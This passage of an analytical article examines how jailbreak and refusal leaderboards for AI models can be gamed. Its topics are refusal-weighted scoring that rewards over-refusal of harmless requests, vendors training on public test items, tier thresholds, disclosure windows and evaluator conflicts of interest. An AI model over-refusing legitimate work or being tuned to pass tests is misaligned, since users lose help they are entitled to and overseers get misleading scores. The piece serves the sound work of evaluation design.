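score = w × R + (1 − w) × C

where w is more than one half. A vendor can then raise its score by blocking more harmful requests even if it loses some harmless ones, as long as

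loss in C < gain in R × w ÷ (1 − w)

If R has a weight of two thirds, for example, the vendor can give up almost two points of C for every point of R it gains and still raise its score. A weighted harmonic mean, 1 / (w/R + (1 − w)/C), lowers the score much more when either rate is very low.

| Invented model | R | C | Equal weights | Two-thirds weight on refusal | Harmonic, same weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
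| Careful filter | 90% | 90% | 90.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Wide filter | 98% | 78% | 88.0 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 66.7 | 0 |

The wide filter refuses more than twice as many harmless requests as the careful one, yet it wins under both formulas that favour refusal. That result may suit a public chatbot but not a hospital. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, which helps buyers who want a different weighting.

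A vendor could also tune for the harmless requests by training its model to answer the public harmless items and refuse the public harmful ones, without improving its judgement elsewhere. FORTRESS makes this somewhat harder because Knight and colleagues pair each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart, so a filter that reacts only to the subject will get one of the two wrong. But a model can still memorise the pairs. Artificial Analysis's own test is the best protection against this, provided its items stay private and it keeps adding new techniques.

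Harmless requests are hardest to define in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use the same tools. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), of Scale AI, recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's response. They count the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure. This takes more labelling, but it stops a table from treating all refusals as equally good.

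### Tiers and intervals

Small differences in score matter less to a vendor if the table doesn't rank models by them. FAR.AI prints 95% intervals beside its counts of universal jailbreaks and describes its result as two tiers. Gray Swan's tracker gives single percentages on its front page, such as a 2.9% chance of a break on biological misuse for GPT-6.2 Astra and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Reliably telling these two rates apart would take about 29,000 independent attempts on each model.

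The Safety Index has the same limit. Its score would have a margin of error of about 2 points with 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests, rates of about 90% and the two-thirds weight above. In a table of 56 models, many adjacent scores are likely to differ by less than that.

Tiers remove the reward for most small improvements but concentrate it on those that cross a tier boundary. Suppose a model qualifies for the top tier if no more than 5% of 500 attacks succeed. A model with a true attack success rate of 6% has about a 20% chance of qualifying by luck. If its vendor can test five equally resistant versions and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 67%.

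The tester could instead require the whole 95% interval to lie below 5%. The 6% model would then have less than a 1% chance of qualifying. But a model with a true rate of 4% would also fail about 85% of the time, and only a larger test could lower that failure rate. The tester could avoid a fixed pass mark by grouping models that the data can't separate into bands, though a vendor may still care about reaching the top band.

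### Time to fix before publication

Publishing a working jailbreak before the vendor can fix it puts the public at risk. FAR.AI therefore gave the leading companies an unredacted report before it published its leaderboard. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles in which OpenAI asks outside assessors to give AI companies time to fix findings before publication and to let them request redactions.

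The same report shows the vendor exactly what to change to improve its score. FAR.AI avoided rewarding such changes in its first edition by dating the results to the week of 13 July, about two weeks before publication. Later fixes could protect users but couldn't improve the July ranking, though they could improve the next one if FAR.AI reused the same attacks.

The simplest remedy is to publish two results, one from before the vendor received the report and one from a later test with new variants of the attacks, which a narrow fix would not stop. Every vendor would also need the same notice period, since a vendor with four weeks to prepare has an advantage over one with two weeks.

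Redactions need limits as well. Readers lose little if a working prompt is left out, but they cannot judge what the score means without knowing the type of attack, the number of attempts and the affected subject area.

### Penalties for cheating

Antivirus labs could revoke certificates from vendors that cheated. The publisher of a jailbreak table can similarly withdraw a model's score and explain why. If a vendor could save $1.3 million by submitting a special version of its model instead of making a broad improvement, and testers catch such cheating a quarter of the time, the penalty must exceed $5.2 million to deter it. Withdrawing a score can cost the vendor that much only if customers or governments care about the score.

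Gray Swan keeps a change log and invites error reports, which help it correct results but don't penalize anyone. Any penalty should apply only to deception, because punishing narrow fixes would discourage useful repairs.

### Who pays the tester

These designs require publishers to make choices that vendors may dislike, and some publishers depend on vendors for money. Gray Swan helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, according to Kahn. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for a contest Gray Swan launched in October 2026. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers AI companies findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", the document a vendor publishes to describe a new model.

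Staff at the ranked companies also help with some of the research. The paper on the 13-model contest (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 31 authors, 17 of whom worked at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian (2026) openly describes the contest as a collaboration with those companies and two government institutes.

None of this shows that Gray Swan has favoured a customer. OpenAI's models did well in November, but a company that invests heavily in safeguards is likely both to buy outside testing and to get good results. A more practical concern is that if Gray Swan uses similar attacks in private tests and public rankings, a vendor that pays for a private test gets practice for the ranking that its rivals don't.

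Gray Swan also sells protection against the attacks it tests for. Its *Latest News* announces an integration that adds Gray Swan's defences against policy violations and prompt injection to another company's product. The tracker links to an independence policy, which needs to address this conflict as well as customers and sponsors.

The conflict is already visible in the results. On 2 December, Gray Swan added prompt injection results for a model labelled "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", which suggests that the tracker now includes a model with Gray Swan's own protection. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break in the November contest, so a good result for the protected version would be valuable advertising for Gray Swan. Disclosing the protection is better than hiding it, but readers have good reason to want someone else to run that test.

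Artificial Analysis has ties to model developers through NVIDIA and Microsoft, its partners on the list of AI risks. Gray Swan also supported that list, so the two publishers are not entirely independent of each other.

### What counts as independent

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, discloses its funding with unusual precision. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of it was unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers and, as of November 2026, had done no paid evaluations. It bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

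The policy counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they donated. A donation from someone who had left Anthropic a month earlier but still owned its shares would not be included in the 32%. Even so, readers of a league table would learn much more from a published figure for the share of revenue that comes from ranked companies and their staff than from a list of sponsors.

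Transluce wrote its policy to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and use a checklist to disclose potential conflicts.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that the standard is full of loopholes. The checklist covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. One evaluator in a recent assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No"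 for simultaneous employment. METR had evidently told readers about the talks anyway, since Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from METR's own disclosures.

This is the most convincing of the criticisms, because a question about recent and prospective jobs would be easy to add. The answers need not disqualify anyone. Many people who know how to test advanced models have probably worked for a company that builds them, and banning them could leave too few testers.

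Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose a competitor's stake in them but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. The example is Goodfire, which OpenAI chose as an assessor in November 2026, after Anthropic had invested in it in 2025. Bak-Coleman accepts that the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The gap still matters for league tables because a vendor can gain as much when a rival scores badly as when it scores well itself.

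People involved in the forum responded to the first part of Bak-Coleman's criticism by pointing to AEF-1. The second part, published on 3 December, was about AEF-1. AI companies also have their own definitions of an independent evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

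Operational dependence is hard to avoid for evaluators who need special access, since a company can decline to invite them back. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't prevent this threat from influencing an evaluation. The publisher of a jailbreak table depends less on the vendor if it tests the product customers get, because it can buy the same access as anyone else. The vendor could still close the publisher's accounts, but that would be harder to explain than not renewing a private arrangement.
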